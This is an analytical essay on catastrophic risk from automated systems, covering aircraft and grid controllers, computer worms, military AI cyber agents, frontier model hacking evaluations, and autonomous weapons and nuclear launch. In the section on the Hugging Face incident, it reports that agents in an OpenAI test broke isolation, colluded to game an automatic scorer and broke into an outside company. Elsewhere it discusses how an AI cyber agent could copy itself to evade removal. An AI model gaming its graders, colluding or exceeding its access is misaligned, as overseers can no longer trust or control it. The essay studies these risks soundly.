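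MCAS overpowered the pilots by activating repeatedly. They could raise the nose, but the false reading remained and MCAS pushed it down again. Following guidance from the American aviation regulator, Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to a problem within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. The Indonesian report, quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, found that this assumption was wrong, especially when MCAS kept activating.

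Here a machine overcame human resistance without any model of people. But MCAS could not stop a crew from switching off the motor that moved the stabiliser. An earlier crew on the same Lion Air plane had dealt with the problem by using the checklist for a runaway stabiliser. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* lists the failure to record this in the plane's logs among the nine factors that contributed to the crash. The next pilots lost control because they didn't know what was happening.

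The death toll of each crash was more than three times the 50-person threshold in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. MCAS used no machine learning, so a cap on training compute would not have applied to it. Boeing's remedy was also simple. According to World of Aviation, the company redesigned MCAS to compare the readings from both sensors.

### The 2003 North American blackout

A faulty controller in a plane can crash only that plane, but a failure in a power grid can spread through connected systems. The blackouts of 2003 and 2025 are evidence of how this happens, though AI did not cause them.

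Suppose four identical lines supply a city, each carrying 70 megawatts, and relays disconnect any line that carries more than 100. If one line fails, the others carry about 93 each. If a second fails, the remaining two carry 140 each, so both disconnect and the city loses power. If each line had started with only 50 megawatts, two could have failed and the others would have carried 100 each, exactly at the limit. Grid operators therefore have to keep enough spare capacity to survive the loss of any single part, and after a loss they have 30 minutes to prepare for the next one.

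According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the grid around Cleveland and Akron, Ohio, could still have survived any one of more than 800 possible equipment losses just after 3 p.m. on August 14, 2003, but it was collapsing an hour later.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:14 p.m. | Alarm software fails at FirstEnergy, the local power company |
| 2:54 p.m. | The backup server fails too |
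| 3:05 to 3:41 p.m. | Three major lines touch overgrown trees and disconnect |
| 4:05:57 p.m. | A relay disconnects a fourth line, which is overloaded but has no short circuit |
| 4:13 p.m. | More than 508 generating units at 265 power plants have gone offline |

The backup server failed because FirstEnergy's system had moved the stalled alarm program onto it without fixing the program. FirstEnergy's computer staff were working on the servers but didn't tell the grid operators, who took the absence of alarms to mean that all was well. When other companies phoned to report problems, the operators discounted the warnings because the outdated information on their screens showed no problem.

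For about an hour, people could have stopped the failure. The task force concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05:57 could have prevented the wider blackout. That is about 2.4 percent of the 61,800 megawatts the blackout eventually affected. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for cutting demand, and its operators didn't try to do it by hand.

After 4:05:57 it was too late to stop the blackout. Relays disconnected thirteen more important lines in under five minutes, and each disconnection shifted power onto the remaining lines. The task force called these relays the "common mode of failure" that made the blackout spread faster. They all worked according to their settings, so an inspector who tested each one separately would have found nothing broken, as with the trading programs in the 2010 flash crash.

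The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people. Some places in the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost to the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion. Even the highest estimate is a thousandth of the $10 trillion that Bostrom and Cirkovic count as a global catastrophe.

### The 2025 Iberian blackout

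Mainland Spain and Portugal, where more than 50 million people live, lost all power at 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years. It was also the first to which excessive voltage contributed.

The voltage on a grid tends to rise when its lines carry little power. Some generators, and large coils called shunt reactors, can lower it by absorbing reactive power. But automatic protection disconnects generators if the voltage gets too high. They then stop absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further and more generators disconnect.

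According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), generators producing 355 megawatts near Granada disconnected at 12:32:57. Another 727 megawatts disconnected at 12:33:16, and 928 more a second later. These losses came to about 8 percent of Spanish demand. Spain and Portugal then fell out of step with the rest of the European grid, and by 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first loss, all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

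Spain had shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage, but operators had connected only about 58 percent of their capacity, partly because they had disconnected some earlier when the voltage was low. Operators had to switch the reactors by hand and ran out of time. Many solar and wind plants could not help lower the voltage because their settings kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage.

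Automatic systems did cut off customers, which could have stopped the 2003 blackout, but it didn't work this time because the problem was high voltage. Engineers had designed this safeguard for a different kind of failure. Cutting demand helps when generators can't supply enough power, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which can push the voltage up.

Engineers had restarted eight separate parts of the Spanish grid by 3:30 p.m., according to Power Peak Digest. They fully restored the Portuguese transmission grid by 12:22 a.m. and the Spanish one by 4 a.m., about 12 and 15½ hours after the blackout. Hydroelectric plants and the connections to France and Morocco helped, according to ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025).

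### What learned controllers do now

Everything in these accidents followed fixed rules. Learned controllers get their rules from data or from trial and error, and so far their role in infrastructure is mostly to advise. The best recent overview is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries in all. Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance gives examples of established and potential uses:

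| Where the AI runs | What it does |
|---|---|
| Controllers attached to machines | Detects anomalies, balances loads, keeps equipment in a known safe state |
| Systems that supervise one process | Detects early signs of faults and alerts operators |
| Systems that supervise a whole site | Predicts maintenance needs and recommends actions |
| Business networks | Analyses data and improves workflows, sometimes with language models or AI agents |

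Only the controllers attached to machines act directly on equipment, and CISA describes the AI models those controllers run as lightweight and trained in advance. Language models mostly work on the business side, often with data copied out of the control network. However, equipment makers are adding AI to their devices, and CISA and its partner agencies expect more devices to include AI that can change how equipment is controlled.

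Researchers have tested more ambitious systems in simulation. Since 2019 the French grid operator RTE has organised competitions in which programs run a simulated power network, for example by changing how lines connect inside substations. In 2018 Google announced that a learned system was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. Conventional controls checked each instruction against safety limits, and staff could take over at any time. This shows that a learned controller can run industrial equipment, but not that one could safely run a grid, because the Google system had these safeguards and overheated servers are a much smaller problem than a blackout.

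The guidance recommends that companies limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions, and that they set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to people. The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The guidance is voluntary, but the EU has separate legal duties for some AI in critical infrastructure.

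Human approval works well for decisions that can wait, such as when to repair a generator. It would have been useless in the last 24 seconds before the blackout in Spain. Slow manual switching contributed to that blackout, and heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* lists a lack of automation among the factors. The agencies recognise that problems can escalate before operators notice them. For fast processes, the better safeguard is a separate automatic limit that people set in advance and the learned controller can't change.

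### One controller for many operators

Richard Ngo has considered what might happen if a single AI system ran an essential service such as the power grid or the internet. Centralising control could be efficient, but one bug or virus might then disrupt the whole service. Ngo thought this was a fairly predictable problem that "normal mechanisms will handle", especially because people mistrust AI and doubt its reliability. He stressed that his thinking was speculative.

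Ngo is right that engineers and regulators respond to visible failures. Boeing redesigned MCAS, and investigators of both blackouts produced detailed recommendations. The risk of having one controller for a whole continent is clear even without a new theory of AI.

But normal safety mechanisms often start working only after a disaster. The second 737 MAX crash came 132 days after the first. Before the 2003 blackout, NERC, the industry body that set reliability rules for the North American grid, knew that some of its standards were too vague, but it and the industry were slow to fix them. NERC also had no effective way to check whether companies had carried out the recommendations from earlier blackouts. Learning from disasters is tolerable if the first one is survivable, but much worse if the first one is a catastrophe.

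Mistrust of AI may not help much either, because operators can end up with the same controller without anyone choosing to centralise. If one manufacturer supplies most of the controllers in a country, every copy may have the same flaw. Suppose that each of ten regional grids has a 1 percent chance of a serious controller failure in a given year, and that the regions can cope with two failures but not three. If the failures are independent, the chance of three or more in the same year is

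1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ − 45 × 0.01² × 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.00011

or about one in 9,000. If all ten regions use identical controllers that always fail together, the chance is one in 100. Each region still has the same 1 percent risk, so an operator comparing products would see no difference.

Real controllers fall between these extremes. Copies in different places receive different data, and engineers can test a shared design more thoroughly and send a correction to everyone quickly. But buying controllers from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently. The relays of 2003 belonged to many owners but responded to overloads in the same way, and learned controllers trained on similar data might share a weakness that nobody had written into a rule.

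For this reason, Ngo's confidence seems justified for openly centralised systems but less so for systems whose shared design is hidden. Regulators could require companies to report which controllers they use, and could limit how much of a grid depends on one design. These would also be normal mechanisms, but regulators would have to set them up before the failure.

### Manual control, separation and spare capacity

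In all these accidents, people had less time to act than a clock would suggest, because they first had to understand the problem.

| Accident | Time available | Why people didn't stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 610 | up to 13 minutes | The pilots didn't understand why the nose kept dropping |
| 2003 blackout | about an hour before the cascade | Alarms had failed and operators discounted warnings |
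| 2025 blackout | 24 seconds from the first large loss | Manual switching was too slow |

Manual control shortens the time to halt only if people notice the fault, know what to do and can act faster than the harm grows. Automation can make all three less likely. The 2025 guidance warns that workers who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. Regular practice would help, but it can't make a person react in less than a second.

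Separating parts of a power grid can limit a blackout even if no one understands the fault. In 2003, most of New England and eastern Canada's Maritime Provinces kept their power after the grid split because they had enough generation for their own customers. During the 2025 Iberian blackout, the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. Separation mainly reduces the damage per minute, because the harm reaches fewer people. However, a region that depends on imported power may go dark as soon as it is cut off.

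Spare capacity can give operators time to respond to a failure. If the Ohio grid had had more of it, several lines could have failed and operators would still have had a chance to respond. But capacity that takes minutes to switch on is of little use against a failure that takes seconds, as the unused Spanish reactors showed. Companies also have a reason to keep less spare capacity, since the equipment is expensive and sits unused on most days.

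After the cascades stopped, engineers still had to restore power. They did so within days in 2003 and within hours in 2025, largely because automatic protection had disconnected equipment before it was badly damaged. A controller that could bypass that protection and destroy large transformers across many grids would be far more dangerous, since replacements can take many months to arrive. It would need a great deal of delegated authority, but no knowledge beyond a model of electrical equipment. The protection therefore needs to be physically separate from the controller, so that the controller cannot switch it off.

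## Cyber operations

A computer worm gains access to more machines as it spreads, whereas aircraft and grid controllers have only the access people give them. Cyber operations are therefore a good place to look for a narrow program that escapes its makers' control.

### Worms that learned nothing

SQL Slammer, also called Sapphire, began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on January 25, 2003. The program was 376 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph. It exploited a single vulnerability in one kind of Microsoft database software, and each copy did nothing but send itself to random addresses.

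Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, measured how fast this worked. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, and the worm reached more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Growth of this kind slows down as more of the copies arrive at machines that already have the worm. If one of N vulnerable machines has it at the start, and the number doubles every d seconds at first, the time to reach 90 percent is

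t = d × log₂(9(N − 1))

For 75,000 machines this comes to about 2 minutes and 45 seconds. Slammer itself took longer because its copies clogged the networks. Code Red, a 2001 worm that infected 359,000 machines, needed about 37 minutes to double, so the same formula gives more than 13 hours, which is enough time for administrators to do a lot. Many administrators were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which relieved the congestion, but almost every vulnerable machine had been infected long before then. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic.

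Slammer contained no destructive instructions, but the congestion it caused led airlines to cancel flights and put cash machines out of action. The code that picked addresses had two mistakes, so each copy could reach only part of the internet, but the copies started from different points and together covered the rest. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but many system owners had not installed it.

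NotPetya, which spread in June 2017, destroyed data. A White House statement blamed the Russian military, described the attack as part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine, and put the damage across Europe, Asia and the Americas in the billions of dollars (Washington Times, 2018). The Danish shipping company Maersk alone lost up to $300 million (Fortune, 2018). The usual estimate of the total, which also came from the White House, is $10 billion, about as much as the highest estimate of what the 2003 blackout cost the United States.

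The people who wrote these worms supplied all the knowledge. They chose which weakness to exploit, and in NotPetya's case which country to target, before the worms ran. The worms then spread quickly by copying themselves. They had no information about borders or wars, so NotPetya, which Russia apparently meant for Ukraine, also hit a Danish shipping company.

### The argument about military cyber agents

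A worm can't look for a new weakness once people have patched the one it uses. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) worry about a weapon that could find new weaknesses. They define a MAICA as a fully autonomous AI agent that plans and carries out cyber operations, and they think such agents could cause a catastrophe long before anyone builds a superintelligence. Their threshold for a catastrophe is about the level of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people. That is far higher than California's threshold but lower than Bostrom and Cirkovic's.

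They argue from three premises:

1. Developers could soon build such an agent by connecting specialised AI modules.
2. States have strong reasons to build these agents, aim them at infrastructure and deploy them early.
3. An agent that escaped control could spread so widely that people might never remove it.

Dubber and Lazar think other writers on military AI are mistaken to focus mostly on robots. A robot weapon soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, so a single one that goes out of control is more like an industrial accident than a global emergency. Software needs neither, though it does need electricity and working computers, so an agent that destroyed too much infrastructure would also destroy what it ran on. When they wrote, Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind.

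### An agent made of specialists

The first premise relies on a standard model that divides a cyberattack into seven stages, from studying the target to carrying out the attacker's aim. Dubber and Lazar cite existing AI tools that can do each of the first six stages with little or no human help. Their agent would have separate modules for research, network communication, deceiving people, finding flaws and writing code, and an operations module to direct them.

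They admit that autonomous decision-making in the final stage is "the weakest link" and that a reliable operations module was still only a possibility. This concession is bigger than it looks, because the operations module would need knowledge beyond software. In their illustration, a state tells the agent to disrupt a foreign election, and the agent infers from the electoral commission's documents when the commission would be least able to recover. That inference requires information about elections, officials and deadlines. A module that finds software flaws has none of this information, so the operations module would have to supply it, as defenders of the takeover argument expect of anything that coordinates narrow systems.

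Many of the other modules also have broad knowledge. The tools that Dubber and Lazar cite for research and for deceiving people are mostly large language models with a single job, like the trading agent fine-tuned from a general model. Their best example of narrow systems comes from a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, in which programs attacked and defended software without human help. They accept that such contests are much tidier than real networks.

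Still, a state would give the operations module its purpose. It could also choose every target in advance and leave the agent only the technical work. Such an agent would be less flexible but would need much less knowledge, with NotPetya as the extreme case.

Dubber and Lazar also consider the objection that autonomous agents are too fragile to work without supervision, especially if an enemy feeds them misleading data. They reply that software can handle networks more easily than battlefields, because network data arrives in standard, labelled formats. They add that NotPetya and WannaCry, another 2017 worm, together caused more than $14 billion in damage without any adaptive logic. This supports the claim that a fragile agent could do damage, but it is little evidence that one could keep operating for months against people trying to mislead it.

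### Why a state might deploy one

Dubber and Lazar give two reasons for the second premise. One is coercion, since the ability to cut off another state's electricity, fuel or water is a powerful threat. The other is a "cyber dead hand", a system that would retaliate automatically if an attack killed a country's leaders or cut them off. They expect it to appeal most to smaller powers that can't afford nuclear weapons. Fear of falling behind would then push states to deploy agents they hadn't fully tested.

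The argument from coercion is plausible, and NotPetya suggests that at least one state is willing to release a weapon it can't steer.

The argument from deterrence is weaker, because a threat deters only if the enemy believes it. Dubber and Lazar themselves point out, when discussing arms control, that revealing a cyber weapon destroys its value, because defenders can then fix the flaw it uses. A state would struggle to prove that its dead hand would work without helping its enemies disable it, and a routine software update might disable it anyway. An agent that found new flaws itself would avoid this problem, but it would need much more skill and be harder for its owners to predict.

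Dubber and Lazar doubt that a treaty would work, because cyber weapons are cheap, their use is easy to deny, and code spreads more easily than uranium. After a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the U.S. National Security Agency, criminals were soon using them. If a military agent leaked in the same way, it would no longer matter much which states had good reasons to build one, because others could use it too.

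### Removing every copy

The premise about copying has the most support from past worms. Moore and colleagues warned in 2003 that a more sophisticated version of Slammer could have stopped spreading after ten minutes and stayed dormant on more than 75,000 machines, many of which nobody would ever have identified. Dubber and Lazar add that an AI agent could replace the copies that defenders removed. In their view, removing it completely might require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

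Size is an obstacle. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 100 gigabytes, about 270 million times the size of Slammer, and it needs powerful hardware to run at a useful speed. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that a model spread over distant machines would be slow and hard to coordinate, but they think well-funded states could solve this engineering problem within a few years. They also argue that so much traffic would not necessarily give the agent away, since thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large companies before anyone noticed.

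A theft can take one night, while a running model keeps using processors and electricity that somebody pays for. A smaller agent would be easier to hide and would run on more machines, but it would probably be worse at adapting when defenders changed something. Distillation may weaken this trade-off by fitting more ability into a small model.

Defenders also don't need to remove every copy of the agent to stop the harm. To protect a waterworks, engineers have to clear the agent out of its systems, or disconnect the plant and run the pumps by hand. The time to halt might then be a few hours, even if copies survived elsewhere for years, though a plant that reconnects too early may let the agent back in. Dubber and Lazar accordingly recommend that operators separate their networks, keep manual controls and maintain backups that don't depend on computers, but they note that operators often neglect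 these measures because of the cost.

By copying itself, an agent can therefore make itself slower to halt without predicting what people will do. But an agent that survives on thousands of forgotten servers and can't keep a single power station offline is only a nuisance.

### The strongest cyber agents are general

In 2026 the best published results for cyber agents came from general language models, although one might expect specialised systems to lead if specialist modules were the natural way to build such agents. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated attack on a corporate network called "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the first model to finish it was Anthropic's Claude Mythos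 Preview, announced on April 7, 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. These samples are too small to establish which model is better, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, and six in ten with a rate from 26 to 88 percent. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which centres on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed this simulation, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial part.

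These figures date from May 2026 at the latest and may already understate what models can do. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both models were well ahead of that trend.

AISI gave the models access to the network at the start. Nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended systems by itself. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how the models would handle changing resistance, which matters to the takeover argument.

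A chain of 32 steps is much harder than any one of them. If the steps were independent and the agent had one try at each, its chance of finishing would be:

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

An agent that notices a failure and tries something else is far more likely to finish a long operation. With two independent tries at each step, a 90 percent success rate per step becomes 99 percent, and the chance of finishing rises from 3 percent to 72 percent. Real steps aren't independent, but the calculation helps explain why recovering from mistakes matters so much in long operations. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to combine separate discoveries into a complete attack.

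According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and the model's skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. This is evidence that general improvement is enough to produce a strong cyber agent, but not that it is necessary, because developers have put most of their money into general models. A model can also learn a lot about security from ordinary code and text.

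Developers can still restrict what such a model does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable's safeguards block some cybersecurity tasks, although it has the same knowledge as Mythos.

### What smaller models can do

Stanislav Fort, chief scientist of the security company AISLE, has argued that much of this work doesn't need a leading model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he describes testing cheaper models on the software flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. All eight models recognised one of the flaws, including a model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Only one model fully reconstructed a second, subtler flaw.

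AISLE sells a system that finds and fixes flaws, so it gains if customers believe they don't need Anthropic's model. Its staff also helped the models considerably by picking out the relevant code from a very large program and telling them what that code was for. Fort says the tests don't show that these models could find a flaw and turn it into a working attack by themselves.

A follow-up test showed how much the preparation mattered. Fort gave six of the models both the flawed code and the corrected version, three times each. They reported a flaw in the flawed code in all 18 runs, but they also reported one in the corrected code in 12 of 18. Only one model was right every time, and it had failed the easiest of Fort's original tests.

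Suppose a program has 1,000 pieces of code, five of them flawed, and a model flags all five but also wrongly flags two-thirds of the rest. It would raise about 668 alarms, less than 1% of them real. The error rate is probably lower on ordinary code than on corrected code, which closely resembles the flawed original. Even so, the real alarms have to be sorted from the false ones, and in AISLE's product a larger system designed by experts does this. Fort reports that this system, using models from several companies, has found more than 180 flaws that outsiders confirmed. Aspen Digital also stresses the software around a model, though it treats AISLE's comparison with Mythos as the company's claim.

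Large models also perform unevenly. The Decoder reports that in a test by another company, Vidoc, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the subtler flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

None of this is quite evidence about narrow AI. Fort's models are mostly cheap general language models, and one of them, DeepSeek R1, has 671 billion parameters in all. IBM's CyberPal 2.0 models are more relevant because IBM made them specifically for security work. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* reports that these models, which have 4 to 20 billion parameters, matched or beat leading general models on several benchmarks. The largest ranked first and the smallest second at matching reported flaws with the type of weakness behind them. This classification task is useful to defenders, but doing it well falls far short of running an operation.

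### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking skills at OpenAI, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that studies what AI agents can do. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

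The agents seem to have mainly been trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score. They divided up the work, and some ran experiments that risked failing their own task so that the others could learn from the result. Many also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and planned around that.

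All this depended on knowledge that a worm doesn't have. The agents treated other agents as possible partners and predicted, sometimes wrongly, how their work would be judged. Several models took part, including GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model of comparable scale, running with reduced safeguards. The incident is therefore strong evidence that general agents can collude without anyone planning it, but it provides almost no evidence about narrow agents.

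METR's account is limited because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes otherwise.

### Which parts need broad knowledge

An operation can combine parts that need very different amounts of knowledge:

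| Part of an operation | What it requires information about |
|---|---|
| Copying a finished program to vulnerable machines | Almost nothing |
| Recognising a flaw in code that someone has picked out | Software |
| Working through an undefended network | Computers, and what to try after a failure |
| Deceiving employees | People and organisations |
| Choosing targets and timing for political effect | Governments, economies and public opinion |
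| Holding out against defenders who adapt | Whatever the defenders turn to next |

A narrow system could plausibly do the technical work in the first three rows, although the strongest current agents for the third are general. If the software has a serious enough flaw, an attacker often doesn't need to deceive anyone. The political choices need broad knowledge, but a person can make them once, before the program starts, as the NotPetya attackers did.

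Nobody can do the same for the last row, because the attacker doesn't know whether the defenders will install a patch, disconnect whole networks or retaliate against the state responsible.

An attack that does all its damage in the first ten minutes doesn't have to keep working after defenders respond. To reach the $10 trillion threshold for a global catastrophe, it would have to be about a thousand times as costly as NotPetya, which probably means disabling essential services in many countries for weeks. A narrow program could do that only if those services shared a weakness and couldn't run without their computers.

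## Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

A landmine explodes when something heavy enough presses on it. Nobody approves the explosion, and the mine can't distinguish a soldier from a farmer. Most governments and campaigners use a definition of autonomous weapons that includes landmines, although a landmine contains even less information than the Slammer worm. People also give a weapon the power to kill before they deploy it, whereas a worm first has to find a way into other people's machines.

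### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view. The definition covers landmines, missiles that home in on radar signals, and systems that shoot down incoming missiles, some of which have existed for decades. Lundgren and Wood think it is too broad for most purposes. It might include a chatbot that chose people in a foreign country and sent them propaganda.

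Other definitions are much more demanding. The British Ministry of Defence once counted weapons as autonomous only if they could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say that Britain had no autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood reject definitions like this and recommend starting with a broad one, then adding details for each purpose. A broad definition is also better for judging how much harm simple weapons can do, because a demanding one excludes them.

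Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons in September 2026. The definition is close to the American one but covers only weapons whose attacks can kill people. Lundgren and Wood object that this is still too broad, because debris from a missile interceptor can also kill someone.

Selecting a target is a small part of fighting a war. Commanders choose the enemy, area, time and kind of object to attack, and the weapon looks for something that matches. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes weapons from decision-support systems, which process intelligence or recommend targets to people. One such system, Palantir's MetaConstellation, doesn't fire anything, but it has information about far more of the world than a drone does. It combines data from sources such as satellites,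 radar and social media, and can alert staff when it detects something they asked it to look for.

Human approval of a recommended target may be a weak safeguard. People tend to trust automatic recommendations too much, and an officer who approves every target on a list contributes little judgement.

### Mass killing without soldiers

The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks the main danger of autonomous weapons is how many can be used at once. In the World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016), he points out that a million Kalashnikov rifles can kill many people, but only if a million soldiers carry them. Autonomous weapons don't need soldiers to carry them, so a small group with enough money could kill as many people as an army.

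Russell helped make the Future of Life Institute's 2017 film *Slaughterbots*, in which tiny drones recognise people's faces and kill them with explosive charges. He told Crowder (2017) that such weapons become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want". Aguirre, who co-founded the institute, makes a similar argument in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*.

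Russell wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022) that companies were already holding displays with more than 3,000 small drones, although a central computer controlled them. A fully autonomous drone still had to be about 50 centimetres across to carry its processor and power supply. Russell expected specialised chips to allow weapons a few centimetres across, and calculated that a million of them would fit in a standard shipping container. He thought swarms could cause tens of thousands of casualties and eventually millions.

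Paul Scharre, who helped develop the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, agrees that the technology exists but finds the film's story implausible. According to Mind Matters (2018), he argues that the story depends on governments mass-producing tiny drones for large-scale killing, defences being useless, and terrorists obtaining the weapons and being able to coordinate a huge attack. He describes these assumptions as ranging from questionable to "completely fanciful".

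His objections are stronger against terrorists than against governments, which can already manufacture weapons and coordinate attacks. Mass production also seems more likely than it did in 2018. Vladimir Putin said that Russia had made 1.5 million drones in a year, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*. Those drones were for the battlefield. The war in Ukraine has also led both sides to develop defenses, including nets, jammers and drones that intercept other drones. Jamming won't stop a weapon that works without an operator's signal, but a simple barrier such as a closed window might stop a very small drone.

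The limits on fuel and ammunition that Dubber and Lazar describe matter for a robotic tank or a drone that returns to base. But a drone that blows itself up needs only one explosive charge and enough power for one flight, and it needs no repairs. The need for supplies therefore limits how long a swarm can keep killing, but not the size of its first attack.

If each drone can kill at most one person, the number of deaths is

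deaths = N × p

where N is the number of drones and p is the fraction that kill someone. Suppose that p is 0.1, a figure invented for illustration. A container of a million drones would then kill 100,000 people. Reaching the 10 million deaths that Bostrom and Cirkovic count as a global catastrophe would take 100 million drones, or about 100 containers.

The swarm would have no drones left after the attack, so it couldn't hold territory or stop the survivors from reorganising. The people who launched it might try to do both, much as coup plotters might with a robot army.

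### How many drones extinction would take

Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* lists conditions under which autonomous weapons could become a global catastrophic risk. Narrow AI and manufacturing would have to advance faster than artificial general intelligence, drones would have to cost less than $1 each, and defences would have to lag behind.

If one drone in ten killed someone, killing all 8 billion people would take 80 billion drones, so the price of each drone matters a great deal. At a million per container, the drones would fit on about four of the largest container ships.

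| Assumption | What 80 billion drones would require |
|---|---|
| $1 per drone | $80 billion, less than a tenth of annual US military spending |
| $400 per drone, a typical price for a small attack drone in Ukraine | $32 trillion, roughly the annual output of the US economy |
| 1.5 million drones a year, the output that Putin reported | 53,000 years of production |

Even these figures are too low, because p would fall during the attack. Survivors would hide indoors or underground, and some people live on remote islands or work on submarines. Tiny drones have short ranges, so someone would have to carry them close to almost every human settlement. Drones alone are therefore very unlikely to cause extinction. Killing 10 million people would be much easier, because the attackers could concentrate on a few large cities.

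### Autonomy in current wars

Very few drones in current wars are as autonomous as the ones Russell describes. In November 2026, activists said that armies had used drones that could strike independently in some cases but had not deployed them widely, according to an Associated Press report in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Those activists want a treaty, so they have little reason to understate how much armies use such weapons.

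It is often hard to tell how autonomous a weapon was. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information doesn't always show how much people were involved in a particular attack. A Ukrainian speedboat that shot down two Russian fighter jets in May 2025 had nobody on board, but people were piloting it remotely.

Wood and colleagues distinguish autonomy throughout an attack from "last mile targeting", which is more limited. In last mile targeting, an operator flies a drone toward a target and selects it on a screen. If jamming then cuts the connection, the drone keeps tracking the image of the target and finishes the attack by itself.

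Large attacks using last-mile targeting still require many people, because an operator who guides each drone most of the way can attack only a few targets at once. But jamming gives armies a reason to automate more of the flight. A drone that could also find its own target would need a model of what vehicles or people look like, and perhaps of the terrain, but no information about why the war was happening.

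### Nuclear launch and false alarms

Governments already have about 12,000 nuclear warheads, so an automatic system would need only the authority to launch them, whereas someone who wanted to kill millions of people with drones would first have to build the drones. In a 2022 study in *Nature Food*, Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine. Their estimate assumes that burning cities would send 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and other researchers dispute how much would get there. Even without the soot, the explosions could kill far more than 10 million people.

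A very simple launch system might have a single input, which is whether its sensors have detected an attack. Even accurate sensors would make this extremely dangerous, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any day is 1 in 100,000, that the sensors detect 99 percent of attacks, and that they give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. After an alarm, the probability of a real attack is

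(0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.01

About 99 percent of alarms would be false. A system that launched after every alarm would start a war by mistake after less than three years on average.

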